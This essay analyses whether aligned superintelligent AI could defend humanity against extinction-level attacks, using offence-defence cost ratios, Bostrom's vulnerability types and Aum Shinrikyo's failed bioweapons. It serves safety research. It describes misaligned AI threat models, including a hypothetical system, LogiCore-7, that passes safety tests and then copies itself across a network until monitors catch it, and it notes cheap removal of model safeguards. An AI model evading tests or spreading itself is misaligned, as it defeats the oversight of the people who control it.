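# Could aligned superintelligences prevent human extinction if destruction is easier than protection?

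## The question and the terms it needs

Much of the research on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably act in people's interests. Suppose researchers succeed, at least in part, and some AI systems that are far more capable than any human try to keep humanity alive. Other people and other machines might still have weapons that are easier to use than to stop. Could the protectors prevent human extinction? Nobody has settled this, and the answer probably depends a good deal on the weapon.

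Suppose a small apocalyptic group, like Aum Shinrikyo (the Japanese cult that attacked people with sarin nerve gas in the 1990s), gets hold of an AI system that will help with anything. The group asks for a virus that spreads as fast as measles, kills as often as Ebola and passes between people before they feel ill. *ASI existential risk* (Michael Nielsen, 2025) builds a scenario around nearly this request (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Nielsen admits that nobody knows whether such a virus can exist, but he thinks there is a considerable chance, because each of these traits exists in some known virus. The group releases the virus at several airports. Elsewhere, governments and companies use equally capable AI systems to protect people.

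Humanity survives if the virus turns out weaker than the group hoped. It also survives if the protectors catch the group a month earlier, when it orders the DNA, or if they spot the outbreak quickly and get a vaccine to most people before the virus arrives. Even if none of this happens and billions of people die, humanity still survives if enough of the people who live on remote islands or spend months at a time cut off from everyone else are never exposed to the virus.

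### Superintelligence and extinction

Nielsen takes artificial superintelligence to mean systems that can outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. An *aligned superintelligence* is one that reliably acts to protect humanity. A *misaligned superintelligence* is equally capable, but its aims conflict with human survival. Both are hypothetical. Nielsen points out that physics, chemistry, biology and economics would still constrain them. For example, a superintelligence may design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people or machines would still have to make and deliver billions of doses.

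*Extinction* means the death of every human, or of so many that the survivors cannot sustain a population. It is easy to confuse this with much smaller disasters. Nielsen uses "xrisk" (existential risk) for anything from hundreds of millions of deaths upward. By "recipe for ruin" he means a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity, but he also applies the phrase to one that kills more than 90 per cent of people. He adds that nobody knows of such a recipe yet. With about eight billion people alive, a virus that killed 99 per cent of them would leave some 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. Nielsen fairly replies that war and failing infrastructure would go on killing the survivors. Still, anyone who predicts extinction has to show that those later deaths would leave too few people to sustain a population, which is hard to do. *Extinction of the human species*, a review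 of the research on what could kill everyone, finds it unclear how plausible even pandemics and nuclear war are as causes of extinction.

### Three points at which a defender can act

*Prevention* stops an attack before anyone launches or releases anything. In the virus case, that could mean screening DNA orders or arresting the group. *Interception* stops an attack after that point but before it reaches the people it would kill, for instance by detecting the outbreak, isolating the sick and vaccinating everyone else. *Survival measures* are the shelters, stockpiles and barriers that keep people alive through an attack that nobody stopped.

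This scheme slightly modifies the one in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, where Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) distinguish prevention, response and resilience. One of their examples is a terrorist group whose engineered virus eventually kills everyone. They separate the later layers by scale, with response keeping a catastrophe from becoming global and resilience keeping a global catastrophe from killing everyone. They admit that the boundaries aren't crisp. The boundaries are very unclear in an epidemic, since the same vaccination campaign can come too late for one city and in time for the next.

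They usually advise spending significantly on all three layers. The last layer already exists in a crude form, since people are scattered widely over the planet and a few have several years' worth of stored food. How far this would help depends on the attack. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would best withstand global catastrophes, found no place that is resilient against every kind, though Australia does well across the widest range. Isolation and self-sufficiency in food are among the factors that help most often.

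### The pessimistic argument

The argument that humanity would die out in spite of its protectors needs four premises:

1. An attack that could cause extinction is physically possible.
2. Someone, human or machine, will attempt it.
3. The protectors cannot prevent or intercept every attempt.
4. Nobody survives an attempt that succeeds (or too few people do to sustain a population).

A weapon causes human extinction if and only if all four premises are true of it. The first premise depends on physics and biology, so it is mostly outside anyone's control. The second depends on motives. Prevention and interception work against the third, and survival measures work against the fourth.

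For any one kind of attack, this amounts to a multiplication:

P(extinction) = P(possible) × P(attempted, if possible) × P(not stopped, if attempted) × P(too few survivors, if not stopped)

With invented numbers, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 comes to 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halve any one of the four and the total halves as well, however large or small that number was to begin with. *Defense in depth*, an online reference entry on the same framework, draws this consequence for layers of defence whose effects multiply. So a defender who has little hope of stopping the virus can still cut the risk of extinction a great deal by making sure that some people outlive it. (Billions might die all the same, and a defender should obviously care about that too.)

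Multiplying the four numbers can make the risk look smaller than it is, because they are correlated. A group skilled enough to hide from superintelligent protectors has probably also thought about how to reach people on remote islands. An attack might also begin by crippling the protectors, which would weaken interception and survival measures at the same time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss conditions of this sort, such as bad global governance, that weaken the defences without threatening extinction directly.

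The defender needs at least one of the four premises to fail for every weapon, though not necessarily the same one each time, because the attacker needs only one weapon for which all four hold. A defender who beats the virus through survival measures can still lose to some other attack that reaches the islands.

### Where the question came from

The main proponent of the hopeful answer is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. He told TIME in January 2024 that if someone builds a badly behaved system, by accident or on purpose, smarter and better systems will take it down, much as police or armies do. He described this as "my good AI against your bad AI". He had made a bolder version of the claim in 2019, in an online argument with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and several others. The transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio,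 Zador, and More*, records his claim that a second machine, built only to neutralise an evil superintelligent one, "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources. He reasoned that specialised machines always beat general ones.

Even if that is right, it is a claim about machines beating machines. In the virus case, the protectors could delete the cult's AI system within the hour, and the virus would still be in the airports. In a 2019 list of arguments, LeCun himself wrote, "A virus is infinitely less intelligent than you, but it can still kill you", meaning that a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable however clever it was. The people whom the good AI is guarding are physically vulnerable too. The condition about similar resources is also a problem, because a defender with the same budget as the attacker loses if an attack costs a hundredth of what it costs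 to stop.

TIME's interviewer asked LeCun what would happen if attack were stronger than defence. He answered that the AI systems of the day gave would-be bioweapon makers no real help, citing a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He conceded that future systems are "a different story", and proposed releasing the technology as widely as possible so that progress is fast and bad actors always trail behind. The interviewer also objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which protectors would lack in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans already have powerful weapons, which is true but not very reassuring.

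In 2019, Russell called the proposals of LeCun's side, which included armed "protector robots", "frankly terrifying". Bengio took him to mean that the defenders might also turn out misaligned, and would have weapons. Assuming that the protectors are aligned removes that worry, but it doesn't answer Bengio's other question, which was how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash a dangerous AI. LeCun has not changed his mind. Forlini (2026) reported his views on 1 October 2026 in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. His confidence has always rested on more than good AI. In the TIME interview he also argued that intelligence brings no desire to dominate, so a machine would want control only if someone built it that way.

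The pessimistic side owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) proposes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Both fall well short of extinction, so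 the hypothesis could be true even if the fourth premise of the extinction argument is false. Bostrom also mentions a separate version for existential catastrophes, which would include extinction, but most of his paper concerns the lower threshold.

In July 2025 Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, asked whether defensive AI could counter AI systems capable of taking over the world. They concluded that the balance is uncertain, and that humanity may therefore face an existential threat even if someone solves alignment. Part of their reasoning is what they call the single domain theorem, which says that the whole defence fails if the attacker wins in just one domain and that win is enough for a takeover. This is true by definition, and it leaves open whether any such domain exists. They also worry that whoever runs a defensive AI has to obey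 the law and an attacker doesn't, so LeCun's good AI may lack permission to stop the bad one. But they grant that the defender may have legal access to money, staff and official cooperation that the attacker lacks.

Their essay relies on argument rather than measurement, and Barten acknowledged in the comments that AI helped write parts of it. It is mostly about takeover, which people could survive. It gives a reasonably good reason to doubt that alignment alone is enough, but it does not show that extinction would follow.

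### What the question assumes

The question assumes that alignment works for some systems, which many people would dispute. In the 2019 debate, Bengio said it wasn't clear that researchers could handle the problem for sure, though he found it reasonable to think they would in the future. If they can't, there will be no aligned superintelligences to protect humanity.

The question also supposes that not everyone will use the aligned systems, which seems the safer assumption. Nielsen doubts that militaries, or many open-source groups, will accept AI systems that withhold dangerous knowledge. Removing safeguards is also cheap, at least on models that anyone can download. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an existing open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that such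 knowledge gives, whether or not any machine disobeys its owner.

Many writers call a system "aligned" if it does what its owner wants. Barten and Martin call such a system "intent-aligned", and they expect some owners to want their AI to take over. An AI system that does what a doomsday cult wants is intent-aligned, but it is not an aligned superintelligence in the sense defined above. In the virus case, it is the system that designed the virus.

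## What it means for destruction to be easier than protection

Let A be what attackers spend on a particular kind of attack, and D what defenders spend on stopping it. The *cost ratio*, k, is what the defenders must spend per unit of attacker spending to make that attack fail. So the defence holds if

D ≥ kA

Destruction is easier than protection when k is above 1, and an attack of that kind is *offence-dominant*.

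When k is above 1, the defenders lose if both sides have equal resources, but they can win if they have at least k times as many as the attackers. Suppose the attackers hold 1 per cent of the world's resources and the defenders hold the other 99 per cent. Then the defenders can stop an attack with any k up to 99. An attack that takes fifty times as many resources to stop as to carry out is badly offence-dominant, but the defenders could still stop it by using about half of everything they own.

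In the virus case, suppose the cult spends $1 million and the protectors have to vaccinate all eight billion people at $5 each. With these invented numbers, protection costs $40 billion and k is 40,000. But $40 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. So a defender may be able to afford protection even when k is huge, provided that the attackers are poor, the vaccine arrives in time, and there aren't thousands of cults.

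The idea comes from the study of war. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a similar definition from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, who puts the balance at 3:1 if a state has to invest $3 million to beat a state that invests $1 million in defence. A higher ratio in his notation favours the defender, and k in this example would be one third. Garfinkel and Dafoe invert the ratio, so that a larger number means an easier attack, as it does with k.

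They also object to using a single fixed ratio. It implies that if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, which is often false. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. So k can change a great deal with the amount each side spends.

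### What raises the ratio and what lowers it

Barten and Martin attribute much of the attacker's advantage to what they call the "many-to-one" problem: the defender has to secure many weak points and the attacker needs only one. Suppose that guarding a city costs half as much as attacking it. For that city k is 0.5, which is comfortable. But if there are 200 cities, and the defenders can't tell which one the attacker will choose, they have to guard all of them, and k for the whole country is 0.5 × 200 = 100. Defenders with 99 times the attacker's resources would narrowly fail. (Losing one city isn't extinction, of course, unless what the attacker releases there spreads to everyone else.)

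The multiplication by 200 depends on surprise. If an informant names the city, k falls back to 0.5. Attackers therefore put effort into surprise, as the Allies did with a long disinformation campaign before the Normandy landings. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the German army had to spread out across many plausible landing sites, and the Allies got ashore even though landing from the sea was so hard that they suffered several times the defenders' casualties. The attacker also picks the date. If defenders know only that an attack will come within ten years, they have to stand guard for about 3,650 days instead of one.

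The need to stop every attack also raises k. Suppose that each layer of defence lets through one attack in ten, independently of the others, and that every layer takes the same resources. An attack then has a one in ten chance of getting through one layer, one in a thousand of getting through three, and one in a million of getting through six. One layer may be enough for a shopkeeper, who can tolerate some shoplifting. Defenders against human extinction can't allow even one successful attack, so they may need all six layers, which would make their k six times as high as the shopkeeper's.

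Defences that can be copied lower k the most. Suppose a flaw in an operating system costs $1 million to exploit and $50 million to find and repair. Against one attacker, k is 50. But the repair can be copied to every machine for almost nothing. If 200 attackers each spend $1 million on the same flaw, the same $50 million repair stops them all, and k is 0.25. Copying also solves the many-to-one problem, since 200 cities that run the same software need only one patch.

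In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, imagines the extreme case of a free program that finds every bug in any code. Attackers would have it too, but every developer would run it before releasing anything, so there would be no bugs left to exploit. The host, Rob Wiblin, replied that this works for machines because people can rewrite them, but people can't rewrite themselves to fix a weakness that a virus exploits.

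I think Wiblin is mostly right, as vaccines show. A vaccine's design is as easy to copy as a software patch, but someone still has to make eight billion doses and get them into people. Wiblin noted that equipment for cleaning indoor air is an exception, because it would work against many diseases without anyone changing human biology.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Superintelligence would probably multiply what attackers and defenders can each do, so it matters how k changes when both sides' capabilities grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe tried to work this out with two simple models, one of an invasion and one of a search for software flaws.

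In the invasion example, a border has ten points where attackers can try to break through. To succeed at a point, they need twice the defenders' strength there, and at most one unit of troops can usefully fit at each point. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers crowd into as few points as they can.

If each side has one unit, the attackers send all of it to one point, where they meet a tenth of a unit of defenders. That tenth holds off twice its own size, so 0.8 units break through. With two units each, 1.2 break through. With four each, 0.8 do, and with five each, none do. Adding troops to both sides at first helps the attackers exploit gaps, but eventually the defenders have enough troops to leave no gaps.

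The software model is about "zero days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. In a simplified version with 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability x, independently of the other. A flaw is exploitable if the attacker has found it (probability x) and the defender has missed it (probability 1 − x), so the expected number of exploitable flaws is 100x(1 − x).

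| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected exploitable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | about 63% |
| 99.99% | about 0.01 | about 1% |

The middle column rises and then falls, as in the invasion, but the last column is much less encouraging. At 99 per cent, each flaw is exploitable with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that none of the flaws is exploitable is therefore (1 − 0.0099)^100, or about 37 per cent, so an attacker who needs only one still gets in most of the time. If a single break-in could kill everyone, even defenders who find 99 flaws in 100 are in serious danger.

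This changes a lot if the attacker needs several flaws. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear site, used four separate zero days in Windows. In the simple model at 99 per cent, the chance that at least four flaws are exploitable is under 2 per cent. The result also depends on whether the two sides find the same flaws. At 50 per cent, there are 25 exploitable flaws if the searches are independent, and none if both sides always find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might overlap more than human searchers do, which would help the defender. But their basic model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, whereas programmers constantly do.

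In both models, the attacker's resources stop mattering beyond some point. Five defending units can hold the border against five attacking units or fifty, because at most one attacking unit fits at any point and half a defending unit can hold it there. A defender who has found all 100 flaws is safe however long the attacker searches. The condition D ≥ kA no longer applies in these cases, because the defender needs a fixed amount of resources rather than a multiple of the attacker's. Defenders with ample resources are therefore better off if most threats are like this.

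Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough for rising investment on both sides to favour the attacker at first and the defender later. The defender must win wherever its defence is at full strength, and must be able to afford full strength everywhere. At lower spending, the defence must have gaps worth exploiting. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point.

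Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about full strength everywhere. Suppose missiles are flying at a warship, each interceptor destroys its target 90 per cent of the time, and every missile that survives hits the ship. With one interceptor per missile, ten missiles produce one expected hit and a thousand produce a hundred. To keep the expected number of hits down to one against a thousand missiles, the ship needs three interceptors per missile, since 1000 × 0.1³ = 1. So k (counted in missiles) rises from 1 to 3 as the attack grows. The ship can't keep adding interceptors to the same airspace, because they would get in each other's way.

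Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, though pathogens are central to this question. The number of people to vaccinate and buildings to ventilate is finite, so defenders could in principle cover them all, which gives some reason for hope. But there may be too many possible pathogens to prepare for each one, and a defence that depends on knowing the particular virus may never reach the point where more spending is enough to stop an attack.

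### Why there is no single balance

Besides the weapon, k depends on who is attacking whom and why. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay from the blog The Course Correct, illustrates this with invented countries. Countryland would have to spend three times what mountainous Nationplace spends on defence to take half of its territory, so k is one third. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, with the same army and terrain, the defenders have to spread their forces more thinly, and k rises to 1.

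Whether destruction is easier than protection also depends on what the protection is meant to achieve. Protecting enough people from a virus to sustain a population might be fairly cheap, even if protecting everyone would be hopelessly expensive. The cost of protection relative to the cost of attack therefore differs between the two goals, and the ratio for sustaining a population is the relevant one for extinction.

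The value of k also depends on which country attacks. Suppose Nationplace has built its forces entirely for attack, and Countryland would have to spend six times as much to hold it off. Then k is 6 when Nationplace attacks, compared with 1/3 when Countryland attacks. The essay multiplies the two ratios to get what it calls the compound offence-defence balance, which in terms of k is 1/3 × 6 = 2 (the essay inverts this and writes 1:2). A result above 1 means that both countries do relatively better by attacking. For every unit Nationplace spends, Countryland needs three units if it attacks and six if it defends, so even the weaker side has a reason to strike first.

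This could matter if two hostile states each had a superintelligence to protect them. It matters less against the cult, and the essay agrees that it makes sense to treat the good side as always the defender against lone bioterrorists. But the protectors can still go after the cult before it acts. Finding and arresting a dozen people may take far fewer resources than stopping a virus that has already left the airport, so k can be low for prevention even when it is enormous for interception.

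The essay's last complication is a third country, Stateground, which has a secret stock of biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back home. Countryland then builds impenetrable walls against both neighbours. The walls make it much safer from Nationplace's army, but they would also keep the disease inside Countryland. Stateground no longer has to fear its own weapon, so a purely defensive project has made the worst attack more likely. The story is contrived, but it does seem true that some weapons go unused mainly because they would hurt the user.

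The essay tentatively suggests summarizing a system of conflicts by the geometric mean of their compound balances, but leaves the right method open. I doubt any average works for extinction. If nine conflicts have a k of one third and one has a k of 50, the geometric mean is about 0.55, which looks safe. But if the defenders lack the resources to win the tenth conflict, and losing it kills everyone, winning the other nine doesn't prevent extinction.

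### Whether the balance has been stable in the past

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) thinks people worry too much about destruction becoming easier than protection. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the world nor disappeared. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, even though weapons advanced from swords to airstrikes. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers are also defenders. Hackers need good security themselves, and an invader has to hold the territory it takes.

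Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024). His first objection is that deaths in war don't measure the balance. When defence is strong, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. He suggests looking instead at control of territory, which has become more concentrated. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, and no four groups controlled anything like that 100,000 years ago.

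Scholars disagree about whether easy attack makes war more frequent. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a draft from 1997, the political scientist James Fearon argues that changes in military technology and organisation have had the opposite effect to the one most scholars expect. One of his reasons, as Garfinkel and Dafoe report it, is that easy attack makes the outcome of a war harder to predict, so cautious leaders may decide not to start one. If he is right, the balance between attack and defence could change a lot without changing the death rate.

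O'Keefe's second objection seems to me the most important. If neighbours wipe out a people during a brief period of offensive advantage, that people does not benefit when the balance returns to normal. Short periods of extreme danger can occur even when the balance is stable in the long run, and a single one could be enough to cause extinction.

His third objection is that a misaligned AI system might not have to defend itself against its own weapons. His crude example is an AI that poisons the atmosphere. People need to breathe and the machines don't, so Tabarrok's explanation for the stability fails in this case. (It would still hold for the cult, up to a point, unless its members want to die as well.)

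O'Keefe adds that the worst wars have been getting deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 per 100,000 people worldwide don't appear in the record before 1600, but happen several times a century after that. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as a commenter replied, wars may have become no more destructive for the countries in them and may just involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the country's people but barely shows in the world total. O'Keefe also concedes that even the worst conflicts have killed only slightly more than 1 per cent of humanity.

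There is also plenty of evidence that the balance shifts. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the American National Defense University, describes "a constantly shifting balance between offense and defense" in military history, and attributes the shifts to social, economic and political changes as well as technology. Cannons made castles far less useful. Machine guns and barbed wire later favoured the defence so strongly that the generals of 1914 were surprised. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in War on the Rocks in 2019 that attempts to forecast such shifts often fail, which should make both optimists and pessimists less confident.

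Tabarrok made a better argument later, in *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies will buy any protection that works and costs less than $10 billion, so they won't necessarily lose their carriers. The more an attack threatens, the more it is worth spending to stop it, so defenders adapt and the balance partly corrects itself. In terms of k, it could be worth paying up to a million times what the attacker pays.

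This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which attackers improve and defenders don't. With human survival at stake, defenders should be willing to use almost any resource they have. But the argument assumes that some effective protection is possible and that defenders have time to put it in place. Defenders also can't learn from extinction the way a navy can learn from losing its first carrier.

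I think Tabarrok's evidence shows that cheaper technology doesn't automatically give small groups enormous destructive power. This counts a little against the pessimists, but we can infer very little from it about the k of a weapon that nobody has built.

### Whether one undefended route is enough

Barten and Martin argue in their "single domain theorem" that losing in one domain can be enough to lose everything, for example if a bioweapon is deadly enough. They rate biology as strongly offence-dominant today and cyberattack as moderately so, though they acknowledge that these ratings are speculative.

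Buterin appears to disagree. In the same interview, Wiblin put to him an argument from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who expects AI to speed up every branch of science at once. Dai argues that a single branch that favours attack could be enough to cause extinction. Buterin answered that one offence-dominant domain "by itself isn't a failure condition", because domains where defence is strong can compensate. He mentioned castles and cannons, and said it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attack more than it did a thousand years ago.

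Each of them is right about a different kind of attack. Some attacks succeed only if every step works. For example, a misaligned AI might have to hack a laboratory, make a pathogen there, and then get people to release it. If the hacking has a 1 per cent chance of success and each of the other steps has a 90 per cent chance, the whole plan has about a 0.8 per cent chance, so strong cybersecurity compensates for weak biosecurity. Buterin himself says that fixing cybersecurity would cripple every disaster scenario that depends on hacking.

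Suppose the attacker has three separate routes, any one of which is enough. Two have a 1 per cent chance of success and the third has 90 per cent. If the attacker tries them all, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.1), or about 90 per cent. Barten and Martin are right about cases like this. For example, perfect cybersecurity does nothing to stop the virus made by the cult with its own laboratory, because the cult doesn't need to hack anybody.

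The difference in the resources defenders need is just as large. Suppose stopping an attacker at each of three obstacles takes 500, 80 and 2 times the attacker's resources. If the obstacles are steps in a chain, the defenders can block only the one that takes the least and ignore the others, so k is 2. If they are separate routes, and the attacker can put everything into whichever one is open, the defenders have to block all three, so k is 582. Defenders with 99 times the attacker's resources win easily in the first case and lose badly in the second.

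Barten and Martin tell a hopeful story in which LogiCore-7, a misaligned AI system, passes its safety tests and then copies itself across a logistics network. Security monitors spot strange traffic, and human operators cut it off before it can do much. The plan fails because it has to get past the tests, the monitors and the operators, and it gets past only the tests. The castle example also involves something like a series of required steps, because a conqueror who has knocked down the walls still has to occupy the town, whereas a virus has no such further step at which it could fail.

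Castles and cannons are therefore a poor guide to extinction, but defenders facing several routes to it don't always need a separate defense for each, because some measures work against more than one. Arresting the cult stops it whether it was planning to use a virus or a bomb, and a shelter with several years of food may help in both a pandemic and a famine after a nuclear war. How much effort this saves depends on what the routes have in common, and a superintelligent attacker would presumably look for one that shares as little as possible with the rest.

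## Who would attack, and how many attempts defence must survive

The defence needed depends on how many attackers there are, what resources and skill they have, and whether threats would deter them. A defence that would hold against three hostile governments might fail against three thousand hostile individuals, and a defence against either might not stop a careless biologist who means no harm. Bostrom sorts dangerous technologies into four types according to who would have to misuse them and why.

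### Bostrom's four types

A *type-1* vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people would very probably devastate civilisation with it. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Each bomber would destroy only one city, but Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would attack. If the weapon were instead a virus that killed billions from a single release, one group would be enough, even if five semi-skilled people had to work on it for a year. These attackers are numerous and mostly poor, and threats don't deter those willing to die.

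In *type 2a*, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an ordinary reason to do it. Suppose missile submarines were easy to find and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever nuclear power fired first would then survive fairly well, so two governments that wanted only to be safe might each rush to attack. States have far more money and skill than any cult. The Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. But states are few and have cities to lose, so threats usually deter them. A change of mind in one or two governments could also help a great deal, which isn't true when the attackers are thousands of strangers.

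In *type 2b*, a great many people each do slight damage for money or convenience, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines global warming in a climate several times as sensitive as the real one. Type 2b matters least for repeated attacks, because nobody is attacking anyone and the damage builds up slowly enough for protectors to respond.

*Type 0* is an accident that happens even though everyone involved is well coordinated and normally careful. Bostrom's example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, but got 15 because they wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not add to the yield. If they had made a comparable mistake a decade earlier about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and the atmosphere had been ignitable, the explosion would have killed everyone.

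Accidents can also come from one careless laboratory among thousands. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) describes people who might bring about a catastrophe "through error or terror". Threats of punishment do little to prevent errors, since nobody chooses to make them, but safety rules can help.

A misaligned superintelligence doesn't fit neatly into the four types. Bostrom treats the race to build one as a possible case of type 2a, because a developer that waits until its AI is safe may lose to one that doesn't. But once the machine exists, it is itself an attacker, and more competent than any human one. It might be a single system or thousands of copies with the same aims. Threats could deter it only if the defenders can endanger something it wants.

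### The people who would do it

Bostrom uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He argues that people vary so much that, for almost any act, however self-defeating, a small fraction would choose it. Their reasons might include hatred, revenge, delusion, or just wanting to see what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and could not be deterred, although he has no data behind this figure. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

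Wanting to destroy a city is very different from wanting to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, identified three ideologies that might motivate someone to seek human extinction. Some believers want to destroy a corrupt world so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. Some philosophers hold that only reducing suffering matters, which could in principle justify killing everyone painlessly, though no violent group has yet adopted this as its goal.

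Many of these people want survivors. The radical environmental group RISE planned to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a small group of enlightened revolutionaries, so a weapon that killed everyone would have ruined the plan. This is only slightly reassuring, because a group could release a virus that kills more people than it intended.

Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the chance that terrorists cause existential harm (extinction or a global collapse) to be extremely low in the near to medium term. They are almost certain that at least a handful of individuals want to exterminate humanity, but one person would currently find it much harder to do than a group, and everyone in the group would have to share that extraordinary aim. A superintelligent helper would remove much of this protection, because a lone attacker would no longer have to recruit, for example, a virologist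 with the same aim.

### What Aum Shinrikyo tried

Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of what such people can achieve, since it had a motive, about five years and, according to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, more than $1 billion in assets. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help to avert, then one that only they would survive. He finally decided that they should hasten it, but he still expected them to survive, so even Aum wasn't trying to kill everyone.

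*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with senior members of the cult, some of them on death row, and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises what the interviews revealed. In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin using bacteria its members had collected from soil. They brewed about 450 tonnes of liquid in homemade tanks and sprayed large amounts of it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. The police didn't notice, and nobody seems to have fallen ill. One member had reportedly slipped into a tank and nearly drowned, but he showed no sign of poisoning.

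In 1992 the cult turned to anthrax, and in 1993 it sprayed the bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential neighbourhood. Some birds and pets apparently died, and neighbours complained about the smell. The cult had used a vaccine strain, which two members said they had hoped to make lethal by genetic engineering. In March 1995, Aum released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives the US State Department's figures of 12 dead and about 6,000 who sought medical help, while Kallenborn and Ackerman count 13 dead.

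Bleek thinks the biological attacks most likely failed because the cult never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even with one, they might have failed for other reasons. Other microbes had contaminated at least some of the toxin brew. The anthrax nozzle reportedly spouted instead of spraying, and the cult used it by day, when sunlight and rising air would have weakened the effect. The head of the programme had studied viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig stressed this last problem, saying that a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following the recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes hands-on experience.

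Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded from Aum's failure that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had claimed. Al-Qaeda's attempt to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan also failed, and *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) calls the attempt only "mildly serious".

Bleek is more cautious than Rosenau. He attributes Aum's failures about equally to its bungling and to the difficulty of the task, and he notes that the cult kept trying after every failure. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. With an AI system that would help with anything, the cult could have found out why its yellow liquid was harmless. Aum's record is therefore good evidence about unaided amateurs in the 1990s but much weaker evidence about amateurs with expert help.

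### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

CNAS (2011), the American think tank that published Danzig's study, quotes the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, who compared dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, since many of them turn out to be harmless and some do not. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin before each pull, the chance of surviving six pulls is (5/6)^6, or about 33 per cent. In general, if each attempt causes extinction with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of surviving M attempts is

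P(survival) = (1 − q)^M

Here q is the chance that an attempt gets past prevention, interception and survival measures. A virus that kills a billion people and then dies out counts as an attempt that humanity survived.

| Chance that one attempt causes extinction (q) | Survive 10 attempts | Survive 100 | Survive 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

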